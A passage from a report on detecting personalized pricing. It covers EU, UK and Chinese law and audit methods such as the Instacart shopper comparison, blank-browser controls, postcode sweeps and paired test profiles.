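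This also affects how much Paul can find out. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the GDPR's specific transparency duties for automated decisions apply only when the effect is legal or similarly significant. The general right of access is wider, and a 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. Paul can also object to the use of his data. The pharmacy must then stop using it for direct marketing, but Li doubts that a price counts as marketing. For other uses, the pharmacy can try to show "compelling legitimate grounds" for continuing.

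### Equal-treatment law

EU directives ban discrimination in the sale of goods and services on only two grounds, racial or ethnic origin and sex. Treating women less favourably because of pregnancy counts as sex discrimination, so a shop that charged customers more because it believed they were pregnant could be breaking EU law. The directive that covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation applies only to employment. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending these protections to shops, but member states have to agree unanimously and never have. EU equality law therefore does not stop a pharmacy from charging Paul more because it thinks he has diabetes.

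For race and sex, the main difficulty is indirect discrimination, the near equivalent of disparate impact. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, imagines an online bookshop that sets prices by location to increase its profit. People in streets where most residents are Roma pay 20% more on average. The shop didn't intend this, and delivery costs don't explain it.

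Zuiderveen Borgesius first asks whether this is direct discrimination, relying on *CHEZ* (2015). In that case, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six metres up in mainly Roma districts, where it feared tampering, and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice said this was direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. It protected the woman who complained even though she wasn't Roma. Zuiderveen Borgesius considers the bookshop's pricing indirect discrimination at most, because its reason was profit. That conclusion fits a shop whose software merely found that people in certain streets keep buying at higher prices. But if a shop chose the streets because Roma lived there and it expected them to have fewer alternatives, the profit motive would be a poor defence.

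A practice is indirectly discriminatory if it looks neutral, puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, and has no objective justification. Pricing by location looks neutral, and paying more is a disadvantage. The Court has said the disadvantage doesn't have to be serious. The case then depends on whether the shop has a legitimate aim and its pricing is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

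Zuiderveen Borgesius finds good arguments for and against treating profit as a legitimate aim. Making a profit is lawful, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. In *Achbita* (2017), the Court accepted a company's wish to appear neutral to its customers as a legitimate aim. But it has never accepted profit in general, and the aims it has accepted are more specific, such as preventing fraud. It has also refused to let governments justify discrimination on budgetary grounds alone.

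Even if profit is a legitimate aim, the shop has to show that it couldn't achieve that aim with less harmful pricing and that the harm isn't out of proportion to the gain. He would weigh the size of the price difference, whether the product is a necessity, and how much market power the seller has. These factors would count against a shop that overcharged for test strips. So would a small gain in profit, like the roughly 2% from a crude health flag in the earlier example. He concludes that judges could decide either way.

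He also describes several gaps in the law. A Roma customer who discovered that she had paid more than a friend still wouldn't know that Roma pay more in general, and the statistics to prove it are hard to get. Discrimination law also does little about wrong guesses, such as when a poor student pays more because he rents a room on a rich street. Most laws don't protect poor people as a group. He warns that making wealth a protected trait could let rich people challenge progressive taxes.

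National law often goes further than the directives. Belgian law covers disability, health and wealth in the sale of goods, and deals with the tax problem by allowing differences that have an objective justification. If Paul lived in Belgium, he could bring much the same claim as a Roma customer of the bookshop. An investigator elsewhere in the EU has to check whether national law covers disability or health, whether it applies to shops, and whether diabetes counts as either.

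### Life and health insurance under the AI Act

Apart from its bans, the EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The list of these uses, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes AI systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. It doesn't include retail prices, so the duties would apply to Paul's life insurance but not his meter.

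The EU's AI Act requires insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use an AI system to set prices, to keep the system's logs and to tell customers that it is used on them. Customers can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The Act doesn't forbid insurers to charge ill people more, but these duties would produce records that an investigator could use to prove a case under another law.

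A 2026 amendment delayed the start of the insurance rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were missing, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These will determine whether life and health insurance pricing models fall under the rules, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association.

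One ban in the Act has applied to all sellers since February 2025. It prohibits anyone from using AI to exploit a person's disability, age or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Losing six euros is unlikely to count as significant harm.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. It includes the first EU rule aimed directly at harmful personalized prices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 13 would ban prices based on profiling that are "reasonably likely to cause harm" if the seller knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers wouldn't have to collect extra data to find this out. The European Parliament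 and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the act would apply only a year after entering into force.

Article 13 would be hard to use in Paul's case. The draft's description of vulnerability includes disability, but also refers to circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and diabetes doesn't usually impair anyone's judgment. The certainty requirement is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, 40 of the 88 customers flagged as diabetic had the disease. A pharmacy with that flag could say it wasn't reasonably certain that any particular customer was diabetic, so less accurate guesses would make it safer. The investigator would have to prove the first four claims, as well as the likely harm and the seller's knowledge. Using a health flag without explicit consent is already unlawful and much easier to prove.

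But the proposal would strengthen enforcement by letting the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU.

Consumer and digital rights groups wanted a broader rule. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for a ban on prices based on tracking or profiling, except for reductions. That exception would still let the pharmacy withhold a coupon from suspected diabetics. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), by Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that online vulnerability depends on a person's situation. Exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make anyone easier to exploit, and companies can infer these states from behaviour.

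### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU before the duty to give a price notice took effect in 2022, and didn't adopt it. But its discrimination law is much better for Paul. The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, forbids shops from discriminating because of disability in the terms on which they supply goods. Northern Ireland has separate laws.

If the pharmacy charged Paul six pounds more because its software had labelled him diabetic, he could claim direct discrimination, which the pharmacy can't justify on business grounds. If it charged him more because he buys sugar-free food, he could claim "discrimination arising from disability", which means treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability. This claim suits cases where the price is based on a proxy for disability. The pharmacy would then have to justify the price,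 or show that it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. A pharmacy that used a response score might succeed with the second defence. Paul could still claim indirect discrimination if the pricing put people with diabetes at a disadvantage, though the pharmacy could try to justify that too.

Paul has to show that his diabetes is a disability, meaning that without treatment it would have a substantial, long-term effect on his daily life. Someone who depends on insulin will normally qualify. In *Metroline Travel v Stoute* (2015), an employment appeal tribunal ruled against a bus driver who controlled his type 2 diabetes by avoiding sugary drinks, which it didn't consider a treatment. If sugar-free food is all Paul needs to stay well, the evidence that led the pharmacy to flag him could also weaken his claim.

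The law also protects people who are wrongly thought to be disabled. In a 2019 case about a police officer, the Court of Appeal held that the decision-maker must believe facts that would amount to a disability. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to software, which has no beliefs. A successful claimant can get damages for injured feelings as well as the six pounds.

### China

China has the most direct rule. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, bars companies that make automated decisions from imposing "unreasonable differential treatment" on individuals in prices or other terms. The law defines automated decision-making to include analysing a person's health. It also treats medical and health information as sensitive, so a company that relies on consent to use it needs the customer's separate consent. Fines can reach 50 million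 yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

To use Article 24 in Paul's case, an investigator would need to prove the first three claims and persuade the authority that the price difference was unreasonable, a word the law doesn't define. A guess about illness would be strong evidence that it was, though she could win without it. A simpler rule, in consumer regulations in force since July 2024, bars sellers from secretly charging different prices for the same product under the same conditions.

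The best-known court case predates both rules. In 2020 a woman whose top-tier membership of the travel platform Ctrip entitled her to discounts booked a hotel room through its app for 2,889 yuan. When she checked out of the hotel, she learned that its own price was 1,377.63 yuan. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing ordered Ctrip to pay her 4,777.48 yuan, which was the part of the difference it hadn't already refunded plus three times the whole difference.

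The court relied on consumer fraud, so she didn't have to show that her data or membership had raised the price. She had compared the platform's price with the hotel's, not with what another Ctrip user would have paid. The case therefore didn't establish price discrimination against loyal customers, although Chinese media treated it as a victory over the practice. Paul could bring a similar case if the pharmacy had concealed or misrepresented its normal price for the meter. Chinese law sets a minimum of 500 yuan for damages in consumer fraud cases, so even a six-yuan overcharge could be worth a claim.

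## Comparing the prices shown to real shoppers

The Ctrip customer could tell that she had overpaid because the hotel had its own price for the same room. Paul has no such price to check. He needs to know what prices his pharmacy shows to other customers, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them to look. If enough people check the meter's price at the same moment, an investigator can find out whether it differs between them (claim 1) and whether it correlates with anything about the person (claim 2). Showing that personal data caused the difference (claim 3) is much harder with this method.

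### How to run the comparison

Suppose an investigator wants 200 people to look up the glucose meter. Each step removes an innocent explanation for any differences she finds.

1. She recruits people with and without diabetes and asks them to use accounts they already have. A seller knows very little about an account that someone opened that morning, so it has little to personalize.
2. She fixes the product code, the seller, the shop and the delivery option. If everyone chooses to collect the meter from the same shop, delivery costs can't explain a gap.
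3. Everyone looks at the same moment, usually during a video call. This rules out changes in stock or demand.
4. Everyone takes screenshots of the product page and of the basket, up to the final payment page. The pictures capture coupons and fees, and they let her throw out anyone who picked the wrong pack size.
5. She collects personal details in a survey, having decided beforehand which ones to test. If she tried 20 irrelevant traits and accepted any result that chance would produce one time in 20, she should expect one of them to look important.
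6. She tests whether any of the traits predicts the price.

For *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, 340 volunteers installed a browser extension that collected prices while they shopped for whatever they liked. This is a good way to find shops whose prices vary. Researchers can then examine one of those shops closely with a synchronized test.

### The Instacart study

In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union ran five such tests on Instacart. The tests covered three Safeway shops and two Target shops, and 437 people took part. For four of the tests, shoppers joined an hour-long video call. Researchers helped them put the same 18 to 20 groceries in their baskets, then asked for screenshots and survey answers. Nobody bought anything. Safeway shoppers chose to collect their groceries, and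 Target shoppers entered the shop's own address for delivery.

In the fifth test, the participants sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. They saw the same kind of price variation as the people on the video calls, so the shoppers' different locations don't seem to explain it.

The researchers could use only 193 of the 437 submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. Some people had left out screenshots, and others had chosen the wrong pack size or the wrong shop. Anyone planning a similar test should recruit more than twice as many people as they need.

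Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper also fell into one of seven groups, and the members of each group saw identical prices for every item. This makes it unlikely that Instacart was calculating a separate price for each person. But random assignment and sorting by income would both produce groups like these, so the groups alone can't show which method Instacart used.

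Some shoppers were offered the same price but shown different discounts, which an investigator who recorded only the final price would have missed. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway could buy Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others.

The study can't show whether the tests made groceries more expensive overall, or which shoppers gained and lost, because it doesn't have the prices from before the tests. For a box of Wheat Thins in Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89, and the rest saw between $3.99 and $4.69. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test gave a minority of shoppers a discount. But at the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers had one of the two lowest totals.

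The most quoted figure from the study is that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. This is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends annually. Instacart objected that the researchers had extrapolated a year of shopping from short-term tests on one unusual basket. The company has a point, because a family would pay $1,200 more than another only if it always had the highest total and the other always had the lowest. If Instacart assigned shoppers to groups at random and reassigned them often, a family would be in expensive groups some weeks and cheap ones in others, and much of the difference would cancel out.

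### Looking for a link to the shopper

The researchers then tested whether the survey answers explained who saw which price. They first compared the average prices seen by different groups, such as men and women, and checked whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce.

They also ran regressions, which estimate how much the price changes with one characteristic while holding the others constant. One set of models predicted the total price of a basket. Another predicted the price of each item and gave every product its own baseline, so that it compared the prices different people saw for the same product. The researchers first included only how often someone had used Instacart, then added age, income, gender and race. In both versions, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

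This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers hadn't asked the Safeway shoppers about their past use of Instacart, so the regressions left those shoppers out. The only evidence for Safeway is the simpler comparisons of averages. The report also gives no estimates or margins of error for the regressions, so readers can't tell how large a link the regressions rule out.

With 193 people, the researchers could have detected a strong link between price and a common trait but could easily have missed a modest one. Judging by the published totals, a basket typically differed from its shop's average by 2% or 3%, so comparing two halves of the sample would probably reveal a gap of 1% but not one of half a percent. The gap would have to be larger for a smaller group. If 20 of the 193 had diabetes, they would have to pay nearly 2% more than everyone else before the researchers could expect to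 notice.

A health flag might raise the price of only a few products. In the earlier example, customers with diabetes saw test strips priced $1.20, or about 8%, higher on average. If strips were one of 20 similarly priced items in a basket, the total would rise by only 0.4%. An investigator would have to compare the price of the strips themselves and ask people about diabetes. The Instacart researchers didn't ask about illness or medical products, because they weren't looking for this kind of pricing.

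A larger survey would help, but comparing people with and without diabetes would still understate the effect of a flag that is often wrong. In the earlier example, a $1.60 surcharge showed up as a gap of only $1.20. A seller could also be using data that the survey didn't ask about, such as how long a shopper hesitated over a product.

Comparisons of real customers do sometimes find strong links between personal traits and prices. *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites a 2022 investigation by Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation, which found that Tinder was charging higher prices to people over 30. The Californian lawsuit concerns the same practice.

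### Instacart's answer

Instacart did not deny that customers saw different prices. It told the researchers that it had assigned people to test groups at random, by product category and location, and that the tests used no personal or demographic data. It also said only ten retail partners took part. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge. It had been testing how large that charge should be.

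The study therefore proved claim 1, which Instacart has admitted. Because everyone looked at the same time, the study also ruled out time and stock as reasons for the differences. It didn't rule out chance, which is Instacart's explanation, and it left claim 3 unproven. Instacart has emphasised that Consumer Reports found no evidence of pricing by personal information. That is true, but finding no link in a survey can't confirm that the assignment was random, whereas the company's record of who went into which group could.

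The researchers had some reason for suspicion. In *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) pointed out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight, the pricing firm it bought in 2022, describe grouping customers by purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. They also listed two large data brokers, Acxiom and Epsilon, as sources of Instacart's data. Instacart replied that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". Companies often patent things they never build, so the patents are evidence that Instacart could group customers this way, but not that it did.

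On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and wouldn't say how many customers they had affected. Instacart promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same shop would now see the same prices.

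The promise doesn't cover discounts. Instacart told Consumer Reports that grocers and food brands could still test promotions on its customers. It had earlier told the researchers that brands may use "behavioral data" to decide on offers, so personal data could still affect what people pay. Repeating the September test would be an inexpensive way to check, as long as the volunteers recorded every coupon and fee. In 2025, the researchers recorded discounted prices but not service fees or taxes.

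In a smaller test in November 2025, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 other retailers on Instacart and found similar price variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

### Adding a control

The Instacart researchers compared shoppers with one another. A decade earlier, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues compared each shopper with two blank visitors to separate personalization from differences that have nothing to do with the customer, which they called noise. For example, a shop may change its stock between two searches, or its data centres may be out of sync.

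The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them a dollar each. Each participant's browser kept the cookies it had already collected and ran 20 searches per site on a set of shopping or travel sites. The study covered 16 sites in all. The traffic passed through the researchers' server. Whenever a participant searched, the server sent two identical searches from browsers with no cookies, at the same time and from the same internet address.

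The site should show the two blank browsers the same prices, so any difference between them is noise. If their prices differ on 0.3% of products, and the real shopper's prices differ from one blank browser's on 2%, the extra 1.7 percentage points are a sign that the site treats the shopper differently from a stranger.

On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. But Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites showed significantly more differences for real people than for the blank browsers, and on average the real people saw the higher price. In one case a volunteer saw a hotel for $633 while both blank browsers were shown $565. Nine of the 16 sites showed evidence of personalization, counting changes in the order of search results as well as in prices.

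Between 2% and 12% of volunteers, depending on the site, saw unusually many altered prices. Many of them did so on several sites, which suggests that the sites were responding to something these people had in common, but the researchers could not find out what. They found no link with browser or operating system. They found no link with location either, but that test could not have found one, because every request reached the sites from the researchers' server in Boston. The cookies did not reveal the cause, because most contain just a random string of characters that only the site can interpret.

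Another weakness of the design is that a blank browser looks like a new customer, so a shop that gives new customers a discount would produce this pattern without using any other information about the volunteers. A site that runs a random test may also store the customer's group in a cookie, and the researchers would have counted the resulting differences as personalization. Northeastern University, where they worked, reports that Expedia confirmed it was running extensive random tests but denied varying the prices of rental cars. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by their finding.

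To learn what the sites were reacting to, the researchers had to build fake accounts that differed in one respect at a time. They later developed a browser extension that let shoppers check for price discrimination themselves. In Northeastern University's *New web tool helps online shoppers detect price discrimination on e-commerce sites*, they reported little price discrimination but much more frequent changes to the order of search results.

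An investigator of the pharmacy could combine the two designs by asking each volunteer to load the meter's page twice at the agreed moment, once while logged in and once in a private window. She could then compare prices across volunteers to see who pays more, and compare each volunteer's two prices to see whether the account affects them.

### Trying every postcode

Researchers don't have to recruit shoppers when a site asks for one piece of information before it shows a price. In 2015, a group of Harvard students noticed that the Princeton Review asked for a postcode before quoting a price for online tutoring, and wrote a program to try every postcode. Larson, Mattu and Angwin, in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, improved the program and collected the prices again for the newsroom ProPublica. The most expensive package cost between $6,600 and $8,400, depending on the postcode.

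Larson and colleagues then matched the prices to census data for about 27,000 areas. Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as others to live where the company quoted one of its higher prices.

Differences in income between areas can't explain all of the gap. When the journalists split the areas by income, the ratio was 2.2 in those below the national median and 1.4 in those above it. New York City, where everyone got the highest price, can't explain the gap alone either, because the results were similar without it. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* gives the example of a postcode in Flushing, New York, where 70.5% of residents were Asian, the median household income was only $41,884, and the company quoted a price of $8,400.

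The Princeton Review replied that its prices followed the cost of local tutors and local competition, and that it charged the same price throughout New York City. The data don't contradict this. Race wasn't an input, and the pricing regions were large, sometimes covering several states.

By changing only the postcode, the journalists could see what the same visitor would have paid elsewhere, which proved that the postcode caused the difference in price. They did not prove that the postcode affected the price by revealing race (claim 4), and the regional pattern suggests that it didn't. Their figures also describe the people who live in each area, and the families who asked for a quote may have been a different mix. The finding would be most useful under a law that prohibits disparate impact, and much less useful for showing that a company had guessed anything about its customers.

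### Using trip records that a city published

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and fares, and publishes the data. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, used records of more than 100 million trips between November 2018 and December 2019. (Owens's testimony mistakenly gives the number as 100,000.) They matched the places where trips began and ended to census data on the people who live there.

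With so many trips, even a difference of a fraction of a cent could be statistically significant. Pandey and Caliskan therefore measured the size of the differences with Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They then combined the results for the whole city.

Block Club Chicago's *Uber, Lyft Charges More for Riders Going to Chicago's Non-White Neighborhoods* (2020) reports that fares per mile were higher for trips ending in neighbourhoods with a high share of non-white residents. Fares were also higher where residents were younger or better educated, and for pick-ups in areas with expensive homes.

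Uber objected that the analysis left out factors such as time of day, trip purpose and land use. Lyft called it "deeply flawed" and said race played no part in its pricing. Pandey and Caliskan agreed that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality".

Using fare per mile is a particular problem. Suppose every ride costs two dollars plus a dollar a mile. A two-mile trip then costs two dollars a mile, while a ten-mile trip costs $1.20 a mile, though both passengers pay by the same formula. If people going to some neighbourhoods tend to take shorter trips, their fares will look higher for that reason alone. The city also rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes to protect passengers' privacy, so a researcher can't compare two people who asked for the same ride at the same moment.

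The trip records don't describe the passengers. If someone from a wealthy white suburb visits a school on the South Side, the ride counts as a trip to a non-white neighbourhood. The data can show that a place is expensive to travel to, but not that a company inferred a passenger's race or income.

To deal with the problem of short trips, Slee's *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, updated in September 2026, uses one in 16 of the city's trips to estimate the base fare and the rates per mile and per minute that best fit each month's data. He then maps where actual fares are above or below that formula. Part of the deviation comes from rush hours, when fares are above the formula. He cautions that this data isn't enough to separate all the factors behind Uber's prices.

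### What has happened since the Instacart study

Officials have used the Instacart results mainly as a reason to ask for documents. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes a letter that New York's attorney general sent on 8 January 2026, asking for Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and food brands and complaining that Instacart had hidden its pricing disclosures behind fine print. To win a case under the state's disclosure law, she would have to show that personal data was used to set a price, and the study didn't show that.

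In March, the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026) cited the 23% gap in an inquiry into surveillance pricing, although the researchers had not linked the gap to shoppers' data. The committee more usefully asked for internal analyses of how consumer data influences price differences, the names of outside firms that supply the data, and records of experiments at shops that were not Instacart's partners, such as Target.

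Instacart and Target are among the nine companies that received the FTC's orders in October. James reports that the agency wants to know whether prices for the same product vary with personal data or loyalty program membership. The companies' answers are due around mid-December 2026.

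## Testing with constructed customer profiles

Volunteers can show that some people pay more than others, but an investigator can't make them alike in every other way. Those with diabetes may also be older, shop at different hours or own different phones. If she builds the customer profiles herself, she can make a test profile with signs of diabetes and a control profile that is otherwise identical. She then requests the price of the glucose meter with both profiles at the same moment. If the test profile keeps getting the higher price, the signs of diabetes caused the difference, which proves claim 3, that personal data moved the price.

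### How a paired test works

The investigator opens two accounts on the pharmacy's website on the same day, with the same model of phone, the same town and the same kind of payment card. She then tosses a coin to decide which account gets a history suggesting diabetes. No two accounts are exactly alike. If she always gave that history to the account she opened second, she couldn't separate its effect from the effect of being opened second. Tossing a coin for each pair evens out such differences over many pairs.

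She builds up both purchase histories over several weeks. She then opens the meter's page from both accounts at the same second. She saves every screen up to the final payment page, along with any coupons that arrive by email.

She also needs a third account, identical to the control. The two controls measure the noise, as the two blank browsers did in the study by Hannak and colleagues.

The coin toss also lets her run a simple significance test. If the diabetic history made no difference, the test profile in each pair would be as likely to see the lower price as the higher one. With six pairs, it would see the higher price in all six with probability 1/2⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. This is the simplest case of a permutation test, which reshuffles the labels "test" and "control" many times and counts how often the reshuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

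Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used permutation tests to study Google's advertising. Ordinary significance tests assume that one customer's result doesn't affect another's, which was doubtful here because the simulated users drew on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets. It is doubtful for shops too, because dynamic pricing software may treat 40 accounts looking up the same meter within a minute as a surge in demand. Datta and colleagues could run only ten browsers at once, so they worked in batches and compared each browser only with others in its batch, which stopped changes over time from distorting the result.

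### Does the seller recognize the profile?

A paired test assumes that the pharmacy's software classifies the test profile as diabetic. If the software ignores the sugar-free food because the account is too new, it shows both accounts a price of 30 dollars, as a pharmacy that never prices by illness would.

American officials who test for housing discrimination avoid this problem by sending, for example, a Black tester and a white tester to the same broker, who can see the difference. A website must rely on data. *Your Browsing History May Cost You* (Karan, Balepur and Sundaram, 2023), a study of travel prices, uses "consensus" for what this report calls recognition, meaning that the investigator and the seller agree on who the customer is. It points out that earlier price tests mostly assumed this agreement.

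The quickest check is an ad-preference page, where an advertising company lists the interests it has assigned to a user. On Facebook, according to *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019), the listed interests were the same ones that advertisers could target. If "diabetes" appears for the test profile but not for the control, that suggests the test profile is working. Its absence shows little, because ads can change when the page does not. Datta and colleagues had some browsers visit websites about substance abuse while others waited, and then collected ads from a news site. Only the first group got ads for a rehabilitation centre, yet Google's settings page was the same for both groups. Websites about disability also changed the ads without changing the page. Tests with sites about mental disorders and infertility were inconclusive.

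These pages are also noisy. In *Your Interests According to Google* (2016), several browsers requested the front page of the magazine Wired at the same time. Google assigned all of them an interest in computers and electronics, plus up to two other interests that varied between browsers. Real users don't always find Google's inferences accurate either. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), 65 of 133 users rated Google's list of their interests as moderately or extremely accurate.

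The ads themselves are often a better sign. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) reports that clearly different personas received different ads, while similar ones received consistent ads. For the pharmacy, the investigator would count the ads for glucose monitors or diabetic footwear that each profile receives.

She can also ask a company for the data it holds on the account, as Hazem Salem did with Kroger. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, compared this check with others on the same profiles. They set up nine Amazon smart speakers, each with its own account, and used voice apps from one category on each, such as fashion or dating. A control speaker used no apps. The results for the health and fitness profile conflicted:

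- In reply to the early data requests, Amazon listed the profile's interests as DIY and tools, and at one point electronics. After a later request, it sent no list of interests for this profile at all.
- Amazon showed ads for a dehumidifier and for essential oils to this profile and no other. Both matched apps it had used, one about air quality and one about essential oils.
- Advertisers offered on average about 31 cents per thousand views to reach it, against 15 cents for the control. After a correction for testing nine profiles, this difference was not statistically significant.

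An investigator would have judged the profile a failure from Amazon's file but a partial success from the ads. Amazon also took about 12 days on average to answer data requests, so investigators have to allow for the wait.

Ads and ad-preference pages show what advertising companies have inferred, but the pharmacy may rely only on its own sales records. The best check is therefore a data request to the pharmacy. The investigator should send it after she has collected the prices, because a burst of requests from new accounts could alert the pharmacy. If the pharmacy uses a response score, the data it returns won't settle what it has inferred, and the paired test can show only how the purchases affect the price.

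### Building a diabetic customer

The test profile should show the signs of diabetes that a real customer with the condition would leave, and nothing else that could change the price. The test and control accounts both order groceries and toiletries every week, at the same hour and for the same total. The test account buys sugar-free biscuits and sweetener where the control buys ordinary biscuits and sugar, and whichever basket is cheaper is topped up with washing-up liquid. The names on the two accounts suggest the same sex and age.

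Having the test profile buy test strips too could confound the test. Strips are the clearest sign of diabetes, but someone who buys them probably owns a meter already. The software might respond to that, rather than to her diabetes, by offering her a lower price on a new meter to win her over from another brand, or a higher one because she seems unlikely to switch.

To prove claim 4, that the purchases moved the price by revealing the disease, the investigator needs more than two kinds of customer:

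| Profile | What sets it apart | Price expected if the software guesses diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Sugar-free food | $36 |
| Second test | Diabetic socks and foot cream, but ordinary food | $36 |
| Specialist control | Gluten-free food | $30 |
| Two plain controls | Ordinary food | $30 |

If every profile except the plain controls is shown a price of 36 dollars, the pharmacy may be charging more to anyone with a special diet or a niche habit. If only the sugar-free shopper is shown that price, the software may be responding to something about sugar-free food that has little to do with illness. Datta and colleagues had the same problem because their websites also covered other topics, so they claimed only that visiting the sites had changed the ads.

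Checking a price can change the profile being tested. A control profile that opens the glucose meter's page every day for a month starts to look like someone with diabetes. Iqbal and colleagues dealt with this by starting every visit from the same saved copy of the browser profile and discarding anything websites had added to it. That doesn't work for an account, because the pharmacy keeps the history on its own computers. It is safest to use each account for only one price check.

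Investigators cannot manufacture years of purchases, a prescription record or a credit history for a test profile. Hedges (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies sell retailers "signals" about willingness to pay, generated from consumer profiles that record or infer health conditions. Geoghegan and colleagues explain that brokers build such profiles partly from voting records and social media posts, which an invented person lacks. A pricing system that depends on such data would have none for the test profile and might give it the standard price.

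In 2026, the YouTuber Chris Parr tried to get round this problem by inventing a customer. In an interview with the campaign group Economic Liberties, *Want a Fair Price?* (2026), he explained that companies had been collecting data on him for 33 years, so he preferred to start again. He registered a company in Wyoming under an invented name, got it a credit card, bought a $19.99 phone and switched on all the location tracking he could. He saved $8,793, according to his video's title. The stunt is weak evidence because the invented customer differed from Parr in name, phone, card and history all at once, so nobody could tell which difference had affected the prices.

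Using real accounts is a compromise. The investigator could recruit 100 people who have shopped at the pharmacy for years and randomly assign half of them to add sugar-free food to their weekly orders, and the other half to add ordinary food of the same value. This would randomize only the new purchases, not the past ones, but the accounts would have the long histories that invented ones lack.

### The Kayak study

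Karan and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, ran their test on Kayak, a travel search site where many sellers offer the same flight or room and users don't have to log in. They built nine profiles. Eight imitated men, women, young people or older people by visiting websites from lists compiled by two earlier studies, each of which supplied one list per group. The ninth, the control, visited none of these websites. Every profile started each day with an empty browser, and the eight visited their websites, where trackers could record them. All nine then sent Kayak the same search at the same time from the same place.

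| | Flights | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 58, in 2021 | 116, from October 2022 to January 2023 |
| Different searches | 112 | 50 |
| Sellers | 34 | 427 |
| Average price | $270.45 | $271.99 |
| Price comparisons between profiles | 4.2 million | 11.1 million |
| Comparisons in which the price differed | 190,000 (4.5%) | 204,000 (1.8%) |
| Estimated rate of differences by chance | 8.3% | 2.3% |
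| Estimated average difference by chance | $0.44 | $0.09 |
| Largest expected loss in the main results | about $6 | about $3 |

Their causal model is designed for outsiders, who can't see how a seller sets prices. A fare depends on the route, the seats left, the seller's forecasts and perhaps the customer. If two profiles are shown the same ticket from the same seller at the same moment, only the customer differs, so the other factors can't explain a difference in price. A difference would mean that either the seller or something independent of it, such as Kayak, reacts to the profile.

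The model estimates the probability P that profile 1 sees a higher price than profile 2 from a given seller:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = c + (b₁ − b₂) + (s₁ − s₂)

Here c sets the rate of chance differences, b measures how sellers overall treat a profile, and s measures how this one seller treats it. In one example, the seller is a ticket agency and the profile is one of two meant to resemble older people. The chance rate of 8.3% gives c = ln(0.083/0.917) = −2.40. The profile's b is 1.14 and the control's is −1.12, a difference of 2.26. Their s values are 1.89 and −1.59, a difference of 3.48. Adding c and the two differences gives 3.34, which corresponds to a 97% probability that the older-looking profile sees a higher fare than the control.

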